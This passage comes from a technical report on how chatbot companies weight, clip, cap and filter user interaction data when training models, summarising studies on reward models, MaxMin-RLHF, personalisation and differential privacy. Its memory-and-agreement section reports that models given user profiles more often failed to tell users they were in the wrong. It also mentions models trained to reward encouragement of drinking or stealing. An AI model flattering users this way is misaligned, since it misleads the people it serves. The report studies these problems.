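The developers' 20% does little harm as long as the model can distinguish code from conversation. It mostly makes the model better at code, and software can check much of that code by running it. Counting people equally matters more if the developers' habits spread to other conversations, for instance if the model starts answering questions about holidays in the style of a technical manual.

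Weighting each person equally does not give the small language more influence, because its speakers are few but no less active than average. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes growth across regions and languages, so such groups may be getting more common on ChatGPT. There is a good case for giving them extra weight, because they may have no better model to turn to, and a model that has seen little of a language probably learns more from another example in it than from another example in English. But extra weight also gives each speaker more influence, so the model could adopt one person's unusual spelling.

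Equal weight per person doesn't help with the messages about suicide either, because two-thirds of those 150 people's weight goes to their other messages. The example uses estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent, and that 0.05% of messages directly or indirectly suggest suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new estimate but puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share of users is still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people have conversations with these explicit signs each week.

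These messages look like noise if judged only by their frequency. A rule that discarded the most unusual 0.1% of messages could remove all of them, and the model would learn nothing from the conversations in which a bad answer could lead to someone's death.

In effect, OpenAI weighted these conversations by stakes. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, trained the model on them, and had clinicians write ideal answers and rate the model's. On difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Having clinicians judge the answers lets a company give a conversation more weight without giving that user's rating more weight. This matters because someone who wants help with a suicide plan may give a thumbs-up to the wrong answer, much as the simulated users of Williams and colleagues rewarded encouragement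 to drink or steal. Expert judgment doesn't settle every case, though, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers.

The conversations are also hard to find, and OpenAI warns that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of them. If a detector catches 90% of the 500 messages in the example and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 450 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Giving every flagged message 200 times the normal weight would then mostly amplify harmless messages.

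### What a reward model learns when users disagree

Companies often train reward models on comparisons, in which a user or annotator picks the better of two answers. The usual method gives each answer a score r and assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

It then chooses the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when those choices depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a user's income. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between random pairs of answers, the scores rank the answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random user prefers it to a random other answer.

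Their example is an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. The assistant has three possible answers: omit the grant, mention it in a sentence, or explain it at length. High-income students prefer them in that order. Low-income students like the brief mention best, then the long explanation, then the omission.

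| Answer | Borda count, 60% high-income | Borda count, 80% high-income | Borda count, 60% high-income, who misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the grant | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mentions it briefly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Explains it at length | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When 60% of the students are high-income, the brief mention wins, although most users prefer the answer that omits the grant. Everyone prefers the brief mention to the long explanation, which raises the brief mention's average. Without any comparisons involving the long explanation, the omission would have won by 60% to 40%. The result therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the data. Once high-income students exceed two-thirds of the users, the omission wins with all three answers present.

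The last column shows why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the high-income students claim to prefer the long explanation to the brief mention, the brief mention loses and they get the omission they wanted.

These figures would be the same whether the grant was worth ten dollars to the low-income students or as much as a degree, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons. A company that wants to give more weight to users with more at stake therefore needs other evidence. The standard method does give the right ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, so disagreement does most harm when some answers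 divide people much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a model that catered to the most extreme preferences could do harm.

A reward model can at least detect such disagreement. The researchers developed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data.

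They also tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some people would judge very badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, because without it the new method preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did.

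### Training for the worst-off group

If a company can identify groups of users with different preferences, it can train the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what a group with distinct preferences could have had. The shortfall is at least proportional to

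ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinct its preferences are. If ε is the same, this minimum is 1.8 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback as for one that supplies half.

Their method starts with several reward models, one for each group it hopes to find. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats until the groups settle. In the experiments with two groups, it had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. The language model π then trains towards

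maximise over π: minᵤ Fᵤ(π)

where Fᵤ is the average reward for group u, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest value and updates the model to raise it. *MPO* (2025) notes that this generalises the common approach of giving each objective a fixed weight. Here the weight moves to whichever group is doing worst at the time.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a small language model, with GPT-4 playing users from two groups with different preferences. For comparison, they trained models on a single reward while varying the ratio of majority to minority users. The table shows how often the single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly, and how often GPT-4 judged the trained language model's answers better than the original model's.

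| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the damage already appears at a ratio of 2:1, where the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. A company that averaged accuracy over users would not notice, because the average would be 68.9% at 10:1, about the same as the 68.6% for equal groups.

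MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority and barely hurt the majority. On two other pairs of groups, it also came within about a point of the majority's best result. But the tests used only 50 instructions, so small differences mean little. The method also seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the single-reward model trained at 1:1.

Most users could lose much more when groups' interests conflict. Suppose one version of a model gives 99% of users a reward of 0.90 and the rest 0.50, and another gives the same two groups 0.52 and 0.51. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the second, so 99% of users lose 0.38 and the other 1% gain 0.01. It also has to compare rewards across groups, and users' comparisons between answers don't justify doing that. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model wouldn't change its predictions, but it could change which group looks worst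 off.

Someone also has to choose the number of groups. If there are too few, speakers of a small language may be grouped with speakers of a larger one. If there are many, a few hundred trolls could get their own reward model, and they would often be the worst-off group because the shared model refuses their requests. For people in crisis, the method would optimize for the answers they prefer, which may not keep them safe.

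### Separating users instead of averaging them

Much of the disagreement between users is about style, and the model can answer different people in different styles. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 59.8% preferred expert-level answers and 24.1% preferred ones a beginner could follow. Half wanted long, informative answers, and 36.0% wanted concise ones.

The reward model also used a persona, which is a summary of the user's history. A judge model rated the resulting language model's answers as better suited to the user than ChatGPT's original answers in 61.0% of comparisons, against 52.7% when training ignored personas. The two models scored 77.9% and 77.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so training with personas didn't reduce general ability. Adding the persona to the prompt as well raised the 61.0% to 62.3% but made the model slightly worse at following instructions.

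The judge inferred each persona from the same kind of history, so it may have misread users in the same ways as the model. In a study with ten people, though, the model's answers also beat the starting model's in 74.0% of comparisons. All the users in the automated test had at least ten conversations and had given substantial feedback. The method can learn almost nothing from someone who has sent two messages, so heavy users would probably benefit most.

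Storing a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep only a compact set of learned numbers for each person, which the system places before the request as if it were extra text. A second set of numbers summarises the person's past records, with more weight on those relevant to the request. A record's weight also falls with age in proportion to (1 + Δt)^(−λ), where Δt is the time since the record and the system learns λ during training. A similar factor depends on how many records came after it.

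The method had the best score, or tied for it, on all six tasks in a personalisation benchmark. On one task, predicting which tag a user would give a film, accuracy was 59.5% without personalisation, 65.7% with the past records and 75.1% with the user's own parameters as well. The method stores 130 times fewer parameters per user than an earlier one that trains a separate add-on for each person. But the rest of the model still learns from everyone's pooled data, so a heavy user can dominate it.

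Another way to separate users is to limit where each piece of feedback applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* has a model split a user's reply into parts and sort them into three kinds. A part is a Fix if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, and a Spec if only some need to. A part that gives no reliable direction, such as an unrelated new request, is Null. In the earlier pasta recipe example, the request to make it vegan is a Spec, while a complaint that the recipe leaves out the cooking time would be a Fix.

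The method trains two small sets of added weights on these parts. The Generalist learns from Fixes alone. Training moves its answers towards those the original model would give if given the correction, and penalizes other changes. The Specialist learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or writes advice for one revision. This way, the vegan request needn't change everyone's pasta recipes. The paper reports strong results on MemoryBench and WildFB, two collections of user feedback.

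This limits how widely a lesson applies but not how often one person can train the model, so a developer who sends 1,000 Fixes still trains the Generalist more than anyone else does. The original model also determines which answers count as valid, and in a language it handles poorly, it could misclassify a genuine correction as a matter of taste.

### Memory and agreement

A model given information about its user may also agree with them too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table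 shows how often each model's answers were sycophantic without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model had the user's conversations or memory profile.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
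| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The conflicts were the same for every student, so the verdict should rarely have depended on who was asking. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. Unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user also made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 points.

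Knowing the user better had a clearer effect on political explanations, which moved towards the student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately. More precise user representations might therefore strengthen this tendency.

The models in this experiment had only read about their users. Training on each user's approval could have a larger effect, because a shared model that flatters everyone loses reward from people who dislike flattery, while a model trained only on the approval of someone who enjoys it does not. A persona may also give the model information that it would otherwise have to infer. The model of Williams and colleagues had to infer from the conversation which 2% of users would reward encouragement of a harmful wish, but a summary of a user's history might include that information.

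It seems safer to personalise only what users can judge best, such as length, tone and level of detail, and to keep a shared standard for facts and safety. GPT 5.1's results suggest that a model can use a memory profile without becoming more agreeable, although it found no fault with the user in 41% of its answers even with no context.

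## Reweighting users and limiting extreme gradients

Once a company has chosen whom its model should serve, it can correct skewed data while keeping most of it, either by changing how much each user or example counts or by limiting how far any one of them moves the model in a single step.

### Weights and caps for users

In the simplest scheme, each example from a user with n examples gets a weight of

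n^(−a)

so that user's examples have a total weight of n^(1−a). With a = 0 every message counts equally, and with a = 1 every user does. A company can also cap each user, for example by training on at most 20 of their messages, picked at random. The table applies these rules to the earlier chatbot with 1,000 users, where ten people send 500 messages each and want 500-word answers, while the others send two each and want 100 words.

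| Rule | Share of the ten heaviest users | Effective number of users | Learned answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 71.6% | 19 | 387 words |
| a = 0.5 | 13.8% | 378 | 155 words |
| Cap of 20 messages | 9.2% | 597 | 137 words |
| a = 1 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 104 words |

The best value of a depends partly on how much one person's messages resemble each other. If they are as similar as assumed earlier, 500 messages from one person provide about as much information as ten from separate people, and two provide as much as 1.8. Weighting each user by this effective number of messages corresponds to an a of about 0.7. This gives the most precise estimate of what users in general want, but only if heavy and light users want the same things on average. In the table, they want different things, so a company that wants every person to count equally needs a = 1.

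*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) suggests starting with a cap equal to the median number of examples per user. Here the median is two, so every user would count equally, but training would discard 4,980 of the 6,980 messages. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring online advertising, explains that a low cap biases the result by removing many records, while a high cap makes a privacy-protected result noisier. Its method therefore sets a new cap each day from a percentile of that day's activity. Caps are harder to apply to a group chat because one record belongs to several people. The method in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) keeps as many records as it can without putting any participant over the cap.

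*Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (2026) studies a recommender that learns from pairs of items chosen by the same user. A user with d items contributes d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so a user with 500 items contributes 249,500 and a user with two contributes two. Dividing by the number of items would not be enough, because the first user would still have 499 times the weight of the second. The paper chooses user weights that limit the variance very active users add.

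There is also a case for giving some heavy users more weight. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) gives more weight to very active users with unusual tastes, to counter bias towards popular items. It uses separate exponents for a user's activity and an item's popularity. A chatbot company could similarly give common requests less weight without penalising heavy users who ask about rare subjects.

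### Live tests of user weights

Covington and Adams (2016) report in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that YouTube weighted users equally by generating a fixed number of training examples per user, and that this improved results in live use.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, tested a milder correction on Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with more than 150 million monthly users. When someone opens Xiaobu, a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes five queries the person might want to send, and other software displays up to three of them. KTO then trains the model on whether the user clicked any. Shi and colleagues grouped users by how active they were and gave each group's examples a weight of

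σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5

with both rates in per cent. The weight is 1 for a group with the average click rate, 0.77 for a group one percentage point above it, and always between 0.5 and 1.5. More active groups generally clicked more often, so they got less weight.

In a randomised test, adding this weight raised the overall click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%. Among users who had clicked less than average, the rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85%. Among the others it hardly changed, from 2.01% to 2.03%, so the correction didn't seem to harm the more frequent clickers. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It would lose significance at the 5% level only if repeated displays to the same people made the variance about 7.5 times as large as it would be if all displays were independent.

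The test provides little evidence about stronger corrections, because no group could get more than three times the weight of another, and the weights depended on click rates instead of message counts. A click on a suggested query also doesn't show that the answer was good. Shi and colleagues tested four changes one after another, and the user weight had the smallest effect, a relative gain of 5.7%. Daily updates on recent data added 20.1%.

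### Rare classes and struggling groups

A company can also weight examples by the kind of request. The obvious choice is to make the weight inversely proportional to the number of examples of that kind. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this goes too far, because each new example of a class tends to overlap with earlier ones and adds less information. They weight each example from a class of n by

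(1 − β) / (1 − β^n)

With β = 0, every example has the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency. At β = 0.9, an example from a class with two examples gets about five times the weight of one from a class with 500, compared with 250 times under inverse frequency.

Cui and colleagues tested the formula on photographs, with 200 times as many in the largest class as in the smallest. On a dataset with ten classes, β = 0.9999, which is close to inverse frequency, cut the error rate from 34.3% to 31.1%. On a dataset with 100 classes, the same setting raised the error rate from 65.2% to 74.5%, while β = 0.9 lowered it slightly, to 64.3%. They attribute the difference to the second dataset's narrower classes, which contain less variety. The rarest classes there also had only two or three photographs, so large weights made training depend heavily on a few images. Rare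 kinds of request in a chatbot's data could pose the same problem, and the few messages given large weights may include an error or an attack.

Fixed weights also assume that the rarest group is the one that needs the most help. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let training find out. Like MaxMin-RLHF, their method aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. It keeps a weight q for each group g and updates it with

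q_g ← q_g × e^(η × loss on group g)

before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. A group with a high loss therefore gains weight until the model handles it better. The table compares this with ordinary training and with sampling all groups equally often. It gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Worst-group training |
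|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour in portraits | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling worsened results on the sentence task, apparently because the model concentrated on the rare group at the expense of others. Worst-group training avoided this because it reduces a group's weight once that group's loss falls below the others'.

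Worst-case training gives more weight to examples with high losses, which include outliers, since mislabelled examples keep a high loss however long the model trains. *DORO* (2021) traces much of the instability of worst-case training to outliers, and proposes ignoring the examples with the highest losses at each step. But rare valid cases can also have high losses, so this step may discard them too. The two protections conflict because worst-case training gives hard examples more weight and outlier removal gives them less. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that many attempts to combine them lose desirable properties or lack guarantees that the computation is practical.

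### What large weights cost

Weighting can also leave a company with much less usable information than its dataset's size suggests. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the examples' weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The formula is the same as for the effective number of users, with weights in place of message counts. If all examples are independent and equally noisy, the result is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average.

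With a = 1, the 6,980 messages in the 1,000-user example have an effective sample size of 2,020. Capping each user at two messages would leave 2,000 messages. Keeping the other 4,980 messages from heavy users at tiny weights therefore adds about 20 to the effective sample size.

Weighting by stakes adds far more noise. In the earlier example of a million weekly messages, the company counted each message in a small language five times and each of the 500 messages with signs of suicidal planning 200 times. This reduces the effective sample size to about 58,000, so averages are about four times as noisy as with equal weights. The extra noise is uneven across batches. A random batch of 1,000 messages has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of the 500, and a single one would carry about 17% of the batch's weight, so the weighting in effect turns each of those messages into an outlier.

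Limiting the largest weight to 20 would raise the effective sample size to about 830,000, but it would also reduce the messages about suicide from 9% of the weight to 1%. Collecting more of these messages, or having clinicians write some, avoids the trade-off.

### Weights that fade during training

Weights can also lose their effect on large networks as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting either animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones.

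The shape of the loss explains why. Let m be the margin, or how far an example's score is on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is roughly e^(−m), and giving the example a weight of w changes this to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as requiring a margin about 5.5 larger. That matters when margins are around 2. But a network that can fit every example keeps increasing its margins, and once they reach 500, an extra 5.5 hardly moves the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect. *Contextures* (2025) extends the result to methods that change the weights during training, and proves that under certain assumptions these methods produce the same model as ordinary training.

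Sagawa and colleagues saw this in practice. When they trained on the portraits until the networks fitted them almost perfectly, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-group training. The gains in the table above required stopping early or strongly penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation). Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect, but objected that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to how skewed the data is.

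*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) argues that the problem comes from the loss, not the size of the network. It replaces the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as 1/m^α, where m is an example's margin. In the simplest case, where the examples don't affect one another, a weight of w then multiplies an example's margin by w^(1/(α+2)) instead of adding a constant to it. With α = 1, a weight of 256 makes the margin about 6.3 times as large, and this ratio doesn't shrink as training continues. This cube-root relationship also suggests why the paper's theory favours weights equal to the cube of the imbalance between classes. In image experiments, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in accuracy.

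Another reply is that companies can stop training before the effect disappears. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones. Without weights, the network takes about √R times as long to tell rare classes apart as common ones, or ten times as long when R is 100. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the equivalent of a = 0.5, make it learn both at about the same speed, though the final model is the same with or without them.

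Language models usually train for far fewer passes over their data than Byrd and Lipton's image networks did. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their effect, while normal practice was three or four. Weights also keep their effect as long as users disagree, because no model can fit both a 100-word and a 500-word answer to identical requests. They are most likely to lose it when a company trains repeatedly on a small dataset. DPO's loss has the same exponential tail as cross-entropy, so the effect of weights on a few thousand preference pairs could fade if training continues until the model ranks every pair correctly.

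Capping the number of examples per user may then work better than weighting users. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on the networks, while weighting did not. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies another option, retraining only a network's last layer. A layer with fewer parameters than there are examples can't fit them all, so it has to make trade-offs. Similarly, Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, found that unweighted training often matched or beat weighted training, especially for large models, although they weighted observed clicks against missing ones, not users against each other.

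### Clipping and robust averages

Weights based on counts do nothing about a single example with an enormous gradient. Suppose a batch contains 99 gradients of +1 and one of −100. Their average is −0.01, so one example cancels all the others. If training first clips each gradient to a size of at most 1, the average is 0.98. For a gradient with many components, clipping replaces g with

g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

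where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the limit. The direction stays the same.

Language-model developers commonly clip the gradient of the whole batch instead. This prevents huge steps but would have no effect here, because the batch's gradient of −0.01 is already small. Extreme rewards can also cause problems before the gradient is computed. In the earlier group of 64 attempts, one reward of 1,000 wiped out the differences between the others when the rewards were standardised. Capping each reward at 1 beforehand would have preserved those differences.

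Statisticians have other ways to limit the influence of extreme values. The median is the middle value, which is +1 in this batch. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives +1. The Huber loss grows with the square of the error up to a threshold δ and linearly beyond it, so its gradient is the error clipped to between −δ and δ.

If a recording fault caused the gradient of −100, all these corrections help. If it came from a rare valid case that the model handles very badly, they all slow the model's learning. Clipping and the Huber loss reduce that case's gradient to a hundredth of its original size. The median does not reflect how extreme the gradient is, and the trimmed mean drops it if it falls in the trimmed share.

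Skewed data makes this worse, because a robust average stays close to whatever is most common in the data. The next table shows the answer length the 1,000-user chatbot would learn with equal weight per message and with equal weight per user. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest 10% of values, and the Huber threshold is 50 words.

| Rule | One vote per message | One vote per user |
|---|---|---|
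| Mean | 387 words | 104 words |
| Trimmed mean | 408 words | 100 words |
| Huber loss | 480 words | 100.5 words |
| Median | 500 words | 100 words |

A company has to reweight users before it limits extreme gradients. If every message counts equally, every robust rule moves the model further from what 99% of users want, because those users send a minority of the messages. Once each user has equal weight, the same rules remove the heavy users' remaining influence.

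When a network is trained across several machines, robust averages guard against a machine that sends false gradients, but two studies found that they can also ignore rare classes. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) used handwritten digits, with each class half as common as the one before and no attacker present. Rules based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits. A trimmed mean and a rule that clips each machine's distance from a central estimate did better because both still let rare digits contribute. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) also found that robust rules could learn only the two or three most common classes. Its remedy is to average small random groups of gradients before applying the robust rule, so that each input to the rule is more representative of the whole.

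### Clipping in reinforcement learning

GRPO uses a different kind of clipping, taken from an older method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). When training reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model, both methods multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If the ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, they drop the token from that step.

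*MiniMax-M1* (2025) found that clipping excluded some of the most useful tokens after the first update on each set of answers. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" were rare and had low probabilities, but they often marked points where the model reconsidered its reasoning. The paper's method, CISPO, limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities but lets every token contribute to the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting some bias in return for less variance.

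PPO's limit on the ratio can also turn random noise into a consistent bias. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) considers a token whose ratio is already above the limit and whose true advantage is zero. Suppose noise makes the measured advantage +s half the time and −s the other half. PPO blocks the positive updates and lets the negative ones through, so the average is −s/2 instead of 0. Noisy user ratings could therefore lower the probability of a token that had recently become more common for good reason, such as a library function's new name. However, if the limit is removed, large ratios can amplify noise.

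### Clipping each user

Even when each example's gradient is clipped separately, a user with 500 examples can still dominate a batch. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe a method that limits each user's combined gradient. At each step, it samples n users and a few records from each, then averages the gradients within each user. It clips each user's average to a maximum length of C, sums the results, adds random noise proportional to C, and divides by n. With plain gradient descent, no user can then move the model at that step by more than the learning rate times C/n.

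The noise provides a guarantee about the finished model, called user-level differential privacy. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one user's records, and S any set of possible trained models, such as those that recommend a certain insecure function. The guarantee is

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee was designed for privacy, but it also limits what one person can teach a model.

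Chua and colleagues measured how much this worsens the model's predictions by fine-tuning GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They treated each sender as a user. The median sender had written two emails and the most active 5,049. Chatbot data is similarly skewed. Perplexity is e raised to the average next-token loss and roughly measures how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last two columns show the guarantee's upper limit on the probability of a behaviour that would have a 1% chance without the user's data, ignoring δ.

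| ε | Perplexity | Limit with one account | Limit with five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 18.6 | None | None |
| 8 | 28.3 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 31.0 | 20% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 33.4 | 2.7% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 1.6% | 12% |

At ε = 8 the model is already much worse, and the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing in this example. The actual protection may be stronger than the guarantee, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

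Larger models seem to lose less performance when trained with privacy protection. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, protected single examples instead of users, with ε = 6.8. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, the smallest GPT-2 scored 38.5 and the largest 43.8, compared with 48.1 without privacy. Bigger batches also help, because the noise in the average shrinks as the number of users in a batch grows. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore lose less performance than the Enron figures suggest. But Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the loss of accuracy and efficiency as pronounced, and they train a second system to adjust the clipping limits and noise during fine-tuning.

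Recent work often applies differential privacy to units smaller than a user. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes on Wikipedia and protects each document separately. It notes that VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy from the start, used a unit of 1,024 tokens. Such guarantees are much weaker for someone who contributes 500 documents than for someone who contributes one.

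Clipping and noise can also do the most harm to rare groups. Their examples tend to have larger gradients, so clipping shrinks them more, and noise more easily obscures their weaker signal. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found this disparity in several image and language tasks. In a handwritten-digit experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on the common digits and by 68 on the rare one. But the same paper found no consistent extra loss for minorities in two datasets about people. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that a lower clipping limit can reduce the disparity, because training then needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

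Chua and colleagues also examined a method that discards users whose gradients lie far from the others, which allows less noise if the remaining gradients are close together. The method would have helped only if the distances between most users' gradients were no more than about a tenth of the clipping limit. In their data, the distances were about as large as the limit, so ordinary users' gradients did not cluster tightly enough for outliers to stand out.

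A company that wants to keep a few users from dominating training, but doesn't need privacy, could clip each user's contribution without adding noise. This would avoid much of the downside of user-level privacy, but clipping limits only a user's effect on each update, and small changes can accumulate or grow over many updates. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested per-user clipping, robust averages or user-level privacy on live feedback to a chatbot, and the test on Xiaobu covered only reweighting.

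### One person with many accounts

All limits on users depend on each account belonging to a different person. If one person controls k accounts, the basic guarantee weakens from ε to kε, so five accounts are enough to make most of the limits in the table useless. Chua and colleagues use a tighter calculation for their method, but protection still falls as the number of accounts rises. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) confirmed this with simulated attacks, which succeeded once the attacker controlled enough examples.

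Reweighting can even increase the influence a person gains by opening extra accounts. In the 1,000-user example, one heavy user with 500 messages has 7.2% of the weight under a plain average, and opening more accounts doesn't change that. With a = 1, the same person has 0.1% with one account but 20% after spreading the messages over 250 accounts. With a cap of 20 messages per account, the share rises from 0.9% to 19% with 25 accounts. A company that adopts equal weights without checking for duplicate accounts could give a determined person more influence than they would have under a plain average.

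Counting each phone number or payment card as one user would make extra accounts more expensive. But a family that shares a phone would count as one user, and someone without a card might not count at all.

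## Filtering interaction data and what filters miss

Filtering removes examples before training, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. A company might first remove duplicates and templates, then poor-quality examples, then data from users it doesn't trust, and finally examples likely to teach an unwanted trait. Each step needs a threshold and removes some data the model should have learned from.

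### Duplicates and templates

A filter that looks for exact matches keeps one copy of each text, but it misses copies that differ by a single name. Comparing only the opening catches many of those. Hicke and Tomlinson found WildChat's templates by comparing the first 500 characters. Other filters measure how many short runs of words two texts share, and treat the texts as duplicates if the overlap is above a chosen level, such as 80%. These filters can mistake different requests for duplicates when two people paste the same long contract and ask different questions about it.

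Removing copies also removes the evidence of how many people wanted something. If 300 developers make the same edit on the morning a library renames a function, a filter that keeps one copy leaves a single edit that looks the same as one person's mistake. To avoid this, a company can count how many unconnected accounts sent the text before it deletes the copies, or it can keep a fixed number of copies. In a batch of 10,000 messages with 4,000 copies of one template, keeping 20 copies cuts the template's share from 40% to 0.3%.

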